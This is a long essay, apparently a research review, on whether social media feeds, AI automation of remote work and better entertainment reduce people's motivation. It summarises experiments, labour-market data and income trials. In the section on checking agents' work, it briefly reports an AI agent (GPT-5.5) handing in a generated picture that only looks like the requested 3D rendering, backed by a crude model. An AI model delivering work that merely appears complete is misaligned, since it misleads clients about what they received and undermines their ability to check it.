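Participants in the payment group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index of well-being. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The month without Facebook in 2018 had an effect of the same size. In a later experiment, people who spent an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram gained about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index. Participants given access to the time limits scored 0.04 higher on well-being, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

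The payment group's gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. Concentration is the closest this experiment comes to measuring motivation, but a less distracted person may get further with a difficult task without being any keener to start one. Participants also rated their own concentration, and they knew they had been using their phones less.

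Short videos are a plausible cause of poor concentration, and they have become far more popular since 2020. If a survey finds that people who watch a lot of them are more distractible and have less self-control, the videos might be the cause. But distractible people might also be drawn to videos that end before they get bored, or tiredness might lead to both. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can measure such a correlation more precisely, but it can't distinguish between these explanations if the studies are surveys. The payment experiment avoids this problem because chance determined who cut down. However, it covered social media in general, when short videos were a smaller part of it, and included nobody under 18.

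### Staying because everyone else does

Even someone with excellent self-control may spend hours on an app they dislike if all their friends are on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this among more than 1,000 American college students in 2023, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students they might receive a real offer, at a randomly drawn price, if their answers implied they would accept it.

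Students then considered two other situations. In one, the researchers had also offered to pay all the other participants at their university to deactivate. In the other, all the participants there, including the student answering, would deactivate together.

| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this user leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| This user leaves, and others have offers to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
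| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The answers make sense if being left out is costly. Let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using the app when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) what she gets from staying off it. Set u(0, 0), her situation if nobody uses it, at zero. The price she wants for leaving alone is then

u(1, X) − u(0, X)

whereas the value to her of the app's existence is just u(1, X). For the average TikTok user the first is $55 and the second is −$24, which implies that u(0, X) is −$79. Compared with a campus without TikTok, she is $24 worse off as a user and $79 worse off as the only student who isn't one. She therefore keeps using it.

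About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave the platform. In a later brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that among users who stay on a platform they wish did not exist, fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. By contrast, only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without map apps.

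The result for TikTok is less certain than it looks. When the researchers asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes but only 33 per cent of TikTok users did, far fewer than would pay for students to leave it together for a month. Perhaps a month off appeals to people who would not want TikTok to disappear for good. Also, only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who already had doubts about the apps may have been more willing.

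Still, many of these students used the app daily without coming to prefer a world that had it. That weakens the first step, at least where it relies on usage figures. It gives some support to the fifth, since a large group can want to leave and still stay. If the students all left together, they would not necessarily go back to football. In an experiment about a proposed US ban on TikTok, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps considerably more if everyone left TikTok at once than if only they left.

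### Changing the feed and keeping the user

Researchers can also leave people on a platform and change what it shows them. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abuse. But after three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings towards the other party had not changed significantly. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in those feelings as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

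A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news service, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 per cent. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but polarisation again did not change significantly.

The drop in time spent suggests that engagement ranking works as companies intend. The lack of change in attitudes counts against the view that the same ranking quickly changes people's minds.

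Later experiments changed the content of feeds more selectively. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's X (formerly Twitter) feeds as they read them. A language model scored political posts for signs of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved the highest-scoring posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension altered feeds on the last seven. In total, 1,256 people completed it.

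People who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness also rose or fell while people were reading, but these effects were gone by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, which was too soon to show whether the warmer or colder feelings would last.

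Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, using Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, their 9,386 participants either kept the normal ranking on their desktop computers or got one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and another added news from reliable sources.

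Across the five alternatives, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, equal to about two and a half years of the national trend. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for opponents. Facebook use fell by 22 seconds a day and Reddit use by 12, while X use rose by 19. The phone apps were unchanged, so many participants presumably still saw ordinary feeds for part of the day. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform makes the change for everyone.

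The one-week and six-month experiments found effects of similar size. The comparison is loose, because the treatments differed and Piccardi and colleagues selected users who saw a lot of politics, but it shows no sign that the effect of a changed feed keeps growing over months.

### Switching the algorithm on

Most adults in the 2020 experiments had probably used ranked feeds for years. If a feed influences people mainly when they first start using it, removing it later may reveal little of that influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. This switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others, so the experiment tested both changes.

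Users who switched the algorithm on became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues traced part of the difference to the accounts that people followed. The ranked feed showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some began to follow those activists. Without the ranked feed, these users still saw the activists' posts because they followed them. Scimex notes in *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* that the earlier experiments could not determine whether initial exposure had already shaped people's views.

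This is probably the best experimental evidence that a feed's effects can outlast it. The issues that matter most to someone are also closer to a preference than most outcomes measured in this field. But these users now had different information from people who had never followed the activists, so their beliefs may have changed rather than their preferences.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. In a University of St.Gallen summary of the study, the researchers suggest that deeper identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. A person's willingness to work hard may also change more slowly than such opinions, though nobody has tested this.

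### Attempts to measure preferences

The Facebook deactivation experiment measured something fairly close to a preference, the money value people put on access to Facebook. That value fell after their month away. The app had not changed, so they seem to have wanted it less. But they had also learned what a month without it was like. Some may have valued it highly at first only because they expected to be bored or left out without it, and for them the drop would reflect a change in beliefs rather than tastes.

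If tastes did change, four weeks without a feed was enough to weaken the desire for it. That is hard to reconcile with the argument's sixth step, which requires changes in what people want to be permanent. It would not show, however, that the desire for other things had recovered.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) is a rare attempt to measure how tastes change on a commercial platform over many years. The study is observational rather than experimental. It uses Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to calculate a "barrier to exit", the effort a customer must make before a change in their interests appears in the data.

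The calculation starts with a score for each customer's interest in a category, such as thrillers. In a given period the score is

c = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + m₃r₃ + …

where r is the customer's rating of a book, from one to five stars, and m is how well that book fits the category, from 0 to 1. Rystrøm then works out the customer's normal range, which extends two standard deviations either side of their recent average. When the score goes from above this range to below it, the customer counts as having lost interest. The barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between. Someone who rates one more thriller before dropping the genre has a low barrier, and someone who rates ten has a high one.

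Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the two decades, after adjusting for how many books people rated. This is consistent with Amazon's recommendations making it harder for readers to change their interests, but also with the recommendations improving, so that a reader who was tiring of thrillers kept being offered another good one.

The sample is a more serious problem. The measure can be calculated only for customers who rated many books and whose ratings show a change of interest, which left about 50,000 people from a dataset of roughly 15 million. If a system did trap people in their existing tastes, the most thoroughly trapped customers would be missing from the sample because their interests never changed. Ratings are also only a small part of what Amazon knows, since its system relies heavily on browsing and purchases. Rystrøm concludes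 that the study provides no "smoking gun".

Rystrøm also describes a 2014 study of MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films. The range of films that users saw narrowed slightly over time, but it narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. MovieLens has less reason than Amazon to steer users, so the result is weak evidence about commercial feeds. But it shows that tastes can narrow on a platform without the recommender causing it.

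### What the small effects leave open

An experiment lasting a few weeks can miss a slow change. Suppose a feed reduces someone's willingness to take on anything difficult by 0.01 standard deviations every three weeks. After six weeks the loss is 0.02, which even a very large experiment would probably fail to detect. If none of it fades, the loss after ten years is about 1.7 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the original population to below about 95 per cent of it.

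The long-run loss is much smaller if the change fades as it builds up. In the payment experiment, the remaining effect on use fell by 37 per cent in three weeks, from 19 to 12 minutes. If motivation recovered at that rate, the loss in the example would level off below 0.03 standard deviations for as long as the person kept using the feed. After six weeks, the loss would be almost the same without fading (0.020) as with it (0.016). After six months, the figures would be about 0.09 and 0.03. An experiment as large as that of Stray and colleagues could probably detect that difference, but it would have to measure motivation, which theirs did not.

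Slow effects might also be greatest in children, whom none of these experiments included. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects among participants under 30 as in their whole sample, but they point out that children may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own lapses. A fifteen-year-old who has never had a regular hobby also has no earlier preference to return to. All of the experiments took place in the United States, so they can't show whether feeds would affect people elsewhere in the same way, which the fourth step requires.

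Another limitation is that these experiments treat one person at a time. When a single student leaves Instagram, her friends still use it to make plans. Milli and colleagues (2025) make a related point about the 2020 experiments in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They note that people learn what a ranking algorithm rewards and post accordingly, so a participant with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who were writing for the ranked one. They also asked X users how they felt after individual posts. Posts picked by the engagement algorithm left users feeling worse about their political opponents than posts in a chronological feed did.

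The collective effect might therefore be much larger than the individual one, though it could be smaller in some respects. A person who gives up a feed while friends stay on it loses touch with them, which may cancel out part of the benefit. But that does not explain why a change in ranking, which cuts nobody off, has so little effect.

The largest gap is in what researchers measured. Stray and colleagues' ten main outcomes included polarisation, knowledge, mental health and time on the platforms, but not willingness to make an effort. To test directly whether feeds change that willingness, researchers could give two groups different feeds for a year or more, then offer both the same choice, away from their phones, between something easy and something demanding, such as a film and a language class. If one group chose the film more often, and still did so months later, that would be good evidence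 of a preference shift. Freitas-Groff proposed a similar experiment for predictability.

The small and null results rule out some versions of the first step. Replacing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one does not change the average adult's feelings about political opponents by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation within three months. These feeds contain a lot about political opponents and very little aimed at people's willingness to work, so it would be surprising if they were quickly transforming people's ambitions. Feeds might still reduce motivation just by taking up time, but Facebook users who stopped using it for a month spent some of the freed hours watching television and felt only slightly better. If feeds have made adults much less ambitious, a month without Facebook does not visibly reverse the change.

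## How automating remote work could weaken motivation

A job is one of the largest demands on most adults' time and effort, and feeds compete with it. The argument's second step is that people lose reasons to make an effort as AI takes over remote work. This can happen only if AI is able to do that work.

### How much remote work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, can complete real freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project has a client's brief, the freelancer's starting files and the finished work. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and sound effects for a video game. The median project took a professional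 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The main score, the "automation rate", is the percentage of projects on which the agent wins the vote.

In October 2025 the best agent successfully completed six projects, or 2.5 per cent of the set. These were worth $1,720 in total, an average of about $290, which is less than half the average for the whole set. Agents often produced corrupt or incomplete files, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

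Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November a later version, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The version between them had scored 17.9 per cent. Part of the rise up to July may have occurred because the Center for AI Safety had begun to give agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

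### Why the score is not a share of jobs

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so it does not show that AI can now replace 41 per cent of remote workers. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, or work in a team, such as project management. They point out that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work. These exclusions matter more for employees than for freelancers. A freelancer usually finishes a project by delivering a file, while an accountant in a company also answers colleagues' questions, remembers what went wrong last year and takes the blame if the figures are wrong.

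An agent that succeeds 41 per cent of the time also fails 59 per cent of the time, and somebody has to find out which has happened. Suppose a client lets an agent try first, at a cost of a, then pays c for someone to check the result. If the work is no good, the client hires a freelancer for h. With a success rate of s, the expected cost is

a + c + (1 − s)h

This is less than h, the cost of going straight to the freelancer, only if a + c is less than sh. For the median project, sh is 0.413 × $200, or about $83. In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most agents and $150 for Fable 5. At $50, the client saves money only if the check costs less than $33. At $150, going straight to the freelancer is cheaper. For a project at the average price of $633, sh is about $261, so the client saves money even at $150 if the check costs less than $111.

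Checking an AI agent's work is also difficult. One brief called for a rendering of a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, but GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. The 3D model it supplied was crude, but a client would have had to open the file in the right software to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent.

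Clients will get better at choosing projects that suit an agent. If they hand over only those, the success rate on them may be close to 100 per cent. Knowing how long a project takes a person won't help them much, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at some quick jobs such as transcribing music.

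Lower prices can also lead people to buy more work. Upwork (2026) reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent. If both figures cover the same contracts, total earnings rose by about 65 per cent (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). Some of that money presumably used to go to illustrators and video editors who did not use AI, so the total is weak evidence of how they are faring.

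Past automation also left people other work to move into. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI differs because developers are trying to automate general intelligence, so an AI able to do all of today's remote work could probably learn new kinds of remote work too. If they are right, retraining for another desk job offers only temporary protection. Nobody has yet built such a system, which would have to score near 100 per cent on a much wider range of work than the index covers.

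### Where the remote jobs are

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated how many jobs people could do entirely from home, which is close to the definition of remote work. They used surveys of American workers in nearly 1,000 occupations and ruled out any occupation in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day, or in which handling objects or dealing directly with the public is very important. The remaining jobs made up 37 per cent of US employment and 46 per cent of US wages.

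Dingel and Neiman describe this figure as an upper limit. It includes 98 per cent of teachers, which they thought sensible given how many schools were teaching remotely at the time. Few parents would say that remote teaching in 2020 fully replaced school, and without teachers the figure falls to about 31 per cent.

They then applied their list of occupations to 85 other countries. More than 40 per cent of jobs in Sweden and the United Kingdom could be done from home, but fewer than 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey. The same job title can involve different work in a poorer country, and many workers there have no internet connection. *Who on Earth can work from home?* takes internet access into account and puts the share at one job in five worldwide and one in 26 in low-income countries.

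These figures are a serious problem for the argument's fourth step, which depends on most of the world changing in a similar direction. Even if 41 per cent were the share of remote jobs that AI could take over, which it is not, those jobs would make up about 8 per cent of all jobs worldwide and less than 2 per cent in low-income countries. A farmer in Malawi would still have the same reasons to work. Robots might eventually change that, but this argument is about automating remote work.

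However, remote jobs may influence people who don't have them. They pay better than average, and many are the jobs families hope for when they make sacrifices to keep a child in school. If those jobs disappeared, a teenager in a poor country might lose a reason to study, even if nobody in the family had ever worked at a computer. We can only guess how large this effect would be.

### What has happened to exposed workers so far

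Clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone, so freelance markets should react early to automation. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the work categories most exposed to language models.

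A fall of 7 per cent over more than three years is modest, but throughout that period the best agents could complete very few projects by themselves. Before the July tests, the highest published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent. Demand probably fell because clients used chatbots to do some of the work themselves, or because freelancers used them to work faster. The data stop well before agents reached 41 per cent on the index, so they may be a poor guide to 2027.

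Siddiq and Zhang also measured how well a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings together predicted who got hired. In the exposed categories, this predictive power fell by about 7.8 per cent, while the freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor. If clients care less about a record of good work and more about price, freelancers have less reason to spend years building that record. Another possible explanation is that AI has made everyone's profile equally polished, so clients may value skill as much as ever but have more trouble recognising it.

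Other freelancers are doing better. Upwork reports that earnings rose by 45 per cent in a year for freelancers doing more complex work with AI. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from such work, and the freelancers who took it up early may have been unusually capable. Still, AI seems to have increased the reward for learning something difficult for these people.

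The effects are harder to find among employers. When Upwork released its figures, the economist Nick Bloom, who advises the company, said most firms in his team's survey of nearly 6,000 executives had reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

### What a job supplies besides pay

If AI takes over most remote work, governments might tax its owners and pay everyone else an income, though people without jobs might not be able to make a government keep paying. Whether this income would preserve motivation depends on what people get from a job apart from money.

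The classic study of this question is a 1933 book by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel about life in Marienthal, an Austrian town whose one large factory closed in the Great Depression. Most residents had lost their jobs and had whole days free, yet they read less than before. Loans from the town library fell by about half in two years.

Jahoda later developed a theory to explain what had happened. In her view the obvious function of a job is to provide a living, but it has five others that people tend to notice only when they lose it:

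- It gives the day and the week a structure.
- It brings people into regular contact with others outside the family.
- It involves them in a purpose they share with other people.
- It gives them status and an identity.
- It keeps them active.

Jahoda argued that a job supplies each of these without anyone having to arrange them. Someone who is free all day can in principle arrange them alone, but she thought most people find this hard.

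The theory is mainly about well-being. It supports the argument's second step only if people who go without these things also become less willing to make an effort. That is plausible, but they might instead try harder, just as people who are short of food generally want it more. An unemployed person who misses having a purpose might look for one harder than someone who already has one. The library loans suggest that people in Marienthal gave up, but they had lost their wages as well as their work, and poverty can also make people apathetic. One unemployed woman told the researchers that she wanted to go back to the factory, and "not only for the money", but a survey of one impoverished town cannot show how much of the apathy came from losing the money.

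### Paid work compared with cash

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the two in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. The refugees had fled Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs. Only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month, and on average they spent eight hours of the waking day napping, sitting idle or doing similar things. When asked what they wanted, many requested *haather kaaj*, something to keep their hands busy.

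The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group got a job for eight weeks. On about three days a week, they walked through their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took around two and a half hours. A second group received the same amount of money but only had to answer a weekly survey. A control group answered the survey for a small fee.

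The job raised an index of mental well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The workers were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Since the workers and the cash-only group received the same amount of money, most of the gain must have come from the work.

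After eight weeks, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. The researchers then offered these workers a choice between the unpaid work and an easy activity that paid about $2.50, as much as the average participant had in savings. 77 per cent of them still chose the unpaid work.

These refugees had very little money and had long been idle, yet most of them would still rather work than be paid to do something undemanding. If idleness alone destroyed motivation, the effect should have appeared in this group. Some may have volunteered in the hope of a permanent job. The researchers tried to check this by giving some workers a certificate to use in their next job application, but the certificate made no difference to well-being.

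The experiment supports only part of Jahoda's theory. The researchers found strong evidence that work made people feel more valuable to their families, which fits what she wrote about status. They found little evidence that the company of others or the job's benefit to the community mattered, and working did not change how people spent the rest of the day. They also warn against applying the results to other settings. The job was light, sociable and part-time, with a considerate employer, and a full-time call centre job might have improved people's mood less.

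### The guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. Between October 2020 and March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to everyone there who had been out of work for a year or more, or soon would be. Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Most participants joined a social enterprise that carried out projects for the town, and the rest took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers.

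The first 62 participants formed matched pairs, and one randomly chosen member of each pair started four months before the other. Kasy and Lehner compared early starters with people still waiting. They also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in similar towns, and the town as a whole with a weighted average of other towns.

Participants scored much higher on questions about structure in their day, activity, social contact, shared purpose and recognition, the five things in Jahoda's theory. Across the main outcomes, which also included income and economic security, the gains ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65 on scales from 0 to 1 and largely persisted in later years. Unlike the refugee experiment, this one cannot separate the effects of work from those of pay, because participants' incomes also rose.

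Kasy and Lehner also measured some preferences directly, including patience and willingness to take risks. The job had no effect on them, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small changes. The researchers had expected this after three or four months. The result is a small piece of evidence that losing or gaining work changes people's lives a great deal but leaves some of their preferences unchanged. The experiment did not measure readiness to make an effort, which is different from patience.

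People's actions are more informative. Nobody offered a job after the eight weeks of preparatory training turned it down, though they could have stayed on unemployment benefit. People who had recently lost a job found work faster than similar people elsewhere, although economists might have expected them to stop searching because they could soon claim a guaranteed job. Among those eligible for the scheme, unsubsidised employment rose by 17 per cent and self-employment doubled. After a year or more without work, most of these people evidently still wanted to do something and needed an opportunity.

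A year is short compared with the decades that the argument about AI covers, and almost everyone in both experiments had grown up in a society where adults were expected to work. Neither experiment can show what people would want if they had never had a job and did not expect to get one.

### Money without losing the job

Guaranteed income trials create the reverse situation, in which people keep whatever work they have but need it a little less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest careful US trial, which studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with low household incomes, averaging about $29,900. A random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The others received $50 a month.

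According to the 2026 revision, the payments reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their own earnings fell by about $1,800 a year, or around 16 cents for each dollar they received. Their hours and earnings were 5 to 6 per cent below those of the control group. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

Leisure increased more than any other use of time. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. They reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference was gone by the second.

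A 40 per cent increase in household income reduced work by only about a twentieth, and participants on average spent the extra time on leisure, such as watching television or seeing friends. These results do not fit well with the view that people will stop working once they have some money, or with the view that they will use the freedom to study or start a company. However, an hour or two a week is not much time to find a new purpose, and participants knew that the money would stop after three years.

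Smaller trials are less informative, even though there are many of them. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, collected 30 randomised US trials with published results on employment. On average the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Half the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and those that reported dropout lost an average of 37 per cent of participants before the end. In the four largest trials, employment fell by 3.2 points on average.

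Those four trials imply an income elasticity of −0.18, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in income reduces employment by about 1.8 per cent. If that held for much larger sums, doubling people's incomes would reduce employment by about 18 per cent, and most of them would keep working. It may not hold, because people who receive half a salary still have to work for the other half, and they might decide quite differently if they received a full salary for life.

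Lottery winners come closer to that situation because they keep the money. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts. Winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower, by about $1,100 a year for every $100,000 won. Among American winners, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that annual household earnings fell by about $2,300 for every $100,000 won. Most of these people became somewhat less interested in paid work but did not give it up. Vivalt and colleagues add that lottery players may be richer and fonder of risk than the people a guaranteed income would reach, and that Swedish policies differ greatly from American ones.

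No experiment has taken away people's jobs, kept paying them and followed them for ten years, which would be the closest test of automation. Cash trials leave people's jobs in place, and job trials start with people who are out of work. If the results of both can simply be combined, people who lost their jobs but kept their income would lose opportunity more than motivation. They would be unhappier than before and would still want something to do, but most would not find it by themselves.

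### Giving up on a skill before AI replaces it

People can change their behaviour without losing a job. In Gramatneusiedl, those still waiting for a guaranteed job seemed to have higher well-being and social status than similar people in other towns, apparently because they knew a job was coming. Bad news about the future could also affect people in advance, as in "anticipatory disinvestment", where people stop building a skill because they expect AI to make it worthless.

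Suppose a qualification would raise someone's pay by g a year for 40 years. The person values money a year from now at 1/(1 + r) of its value today, and believes there is a chance h each year that AI will wipe out the extra pay for good. The qualification is then worth

gq + gq² + … + gq⁴⁰, where q = (1 − h)/(1 + r)

With g at $10,000 and r at 3 per cent, the values are as follows:

| Yearly chance that AI ends the extra pay | Value of the qualification |
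|---|---|
| 0 | $231,000 |
| 5 per cent | $114,000 |
| 10 per cent | $69,000 |

If the course costs $100,000 in fees and lost earnings, a person should enrol if they put the risk at 5 per cent but not if they put it at 10 per cent. Experts' estimates differ by more than that, so a few alarming articles could reasonably change the decision. A student who is wrongly put off loses the qualification even if AI never affects the job.

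The student, like the footballer who has read that the game will ruin his knee, has changed a belief and not a preference, so better information could reverse the decision. But reversing it gets harder with time. Someone who skips mathematics at 16 may find technical courses slow and humiliating at 25, and so want to take them less. Employers who can't find trained people may also turn to AI sooner, which would make the original fear come true.

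When demand for one skill falls, people usually turn to another. They lose motivation only if they conclude that nothing is worth learning. The claim that AI will be able to do the new jobs that workers move into matters most here, because it implies that h is high for every desk job. Nursing, plumbing and many other trades would still be open to people, at least until robots improve.

### The fall in computing enrolment

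US computing courses look like a good place to test the idea, because programmers were among the first professionals to see AI do much of their work. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell by 18 per cent and graduate enrolment by 27 per cent. The undergraduate decline must therefore have accelerated, from about 7 per cent in the first year to more than 12 per cent in the second.

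Anticipatory disinvestment could explain this fall, and also why it sped up, since AI agents improved greatly during 2026. But total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, and students who avoided computing seem mostly to have gone to college anyway and chosen another subject. People with ordinary ambitions do the same when one career looks worse, so this counts against the stronger claim that young people are giving up on effort.

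There are several other explanations for the fall itself:

- **Present jobs.** Students may be reacting to the shortage of entry-level programming jobs that already exists, whatever they think AI will do later.
- **An earlier boom.** Computing had been one of the fastest-growing fields in higher education, and some decline might have followed without AI.
- **Foreign students.** US graduate programmes in computing depend heavily on students from abroad, so tighter visa rules or better offers elsewhere could explain part of the larger fall there.
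- **New names.** A student who would once have taken computer science may now take a degree in AI or data science that the college files under another heading.
- **Less need for a degree.** People who want to build software can now do so with an AI model and no formal training, in which case some may be avoiding the course because they are keen to start.

More detailed figures could separate some of these explanations. If expectations about AI are the main cause, enrolment should also fall in other subjects that lead to desk jobs exposed to AI, such as accounting and translation, but not in those that lead to physical work. If visas are the cause, the fall should be mostly among foreign students. Researchers could also ask school-leavers what they decided against and why. But from enrolment they could learn only which skills people chose to learn. To find out whether people had become less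 willing to work at anything, they would have to track how hard the same people tried at whatever they chose instead.

### Whether people find other purposes

Supporters of a guaranteed income often expect that people with enough money would care for relatives, study, start businesses or take up work that pays badly but matters to them. On this view, a job is only one of many ways to get what Jahoda described, and became the usual one because people needed wages. For example, playing unpaid football every Thursday evening provides all five things on her list: a fixed point in the week, company, a team to play for, a modest reputation and some exercise.

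The best evidence for this view is probably that Rohingya refugees were willing to work for nothing, which shows a strong desire for useful activity even without pay. Yet they spent their days idle until somebody organised a job for them. They had little money and few materials, and checkpoints restricted their movements, so people with a secure income in a rich country should find it easier to start something useful themselves. But participants in the American trial had money and freedom, and the average participant did not use them for study, exercise or a business.

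Both results suggest that organisation is what people lack. Jobs come with a timetable, colleagues and somebody who notices if you don't turn up. Choirs, sports clubs and volunteer fire brigades offer the same things, but they need people to run them, and those people may be the first to tire if members would rather stay at home. Governments could pay for such organisations, as Lower Austria's employment service did in Gramatneusiedl when it created jobs to suit the people who needed them.

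How people feel without a job also depends on whether everybody else has one. The refugees' gains seem to have come largely from feeling more valuable to their families, and a family's opinion depends on what it expects of an adult. If half the people on a street lived on a guaranteed income, being out of work might carry little shame and do less harm than present studies suggest. It would also give people less reason to look for something else to do. Feeling useless is unpleasant, but it is one of the reasons unemployed people in these studies were so eager to work, and a society that removed the feeling might also remove a motive.

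## How better entertainment competes with work

A person who takes a job gives up whatever they would otherwise have done with the time. If games, videos and feeds improve, the person gives up more by working, and a wage that was once high enough for them to take the job may no longer be. Economists have tried to measure this effect in young American men who play video games.

Between 2000 and 2017, the annual working hours of US men aged 21 to 30 fell by 10.9 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for men aged 31 to 55. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) asked whether better games could explain some of the difference in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*. Men who lose their jobs have more time to play, so a rise in gaming might be a result of working less rather than a cause. Most of the paper's model is meant to distinguish between these two possibilities.

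### Why extra free time goes to games

In the model, a man divides his free time among several activities. The value he gets from each one is

(θψh)^(1 − 1/η) / (1 − 1/η)

where h is the hours he spends on it, θ is its quality, which is the same for everyone, and ψ is his own liking for it. The number η measures how slowly he tires of it. On Aguiar and colleagues' figures, if he doubles the time he spends on computer leisure, the value of one more hour falls by about 21 per cent. If he doubles the time he spends socialising, it falls by about 72 per cent.

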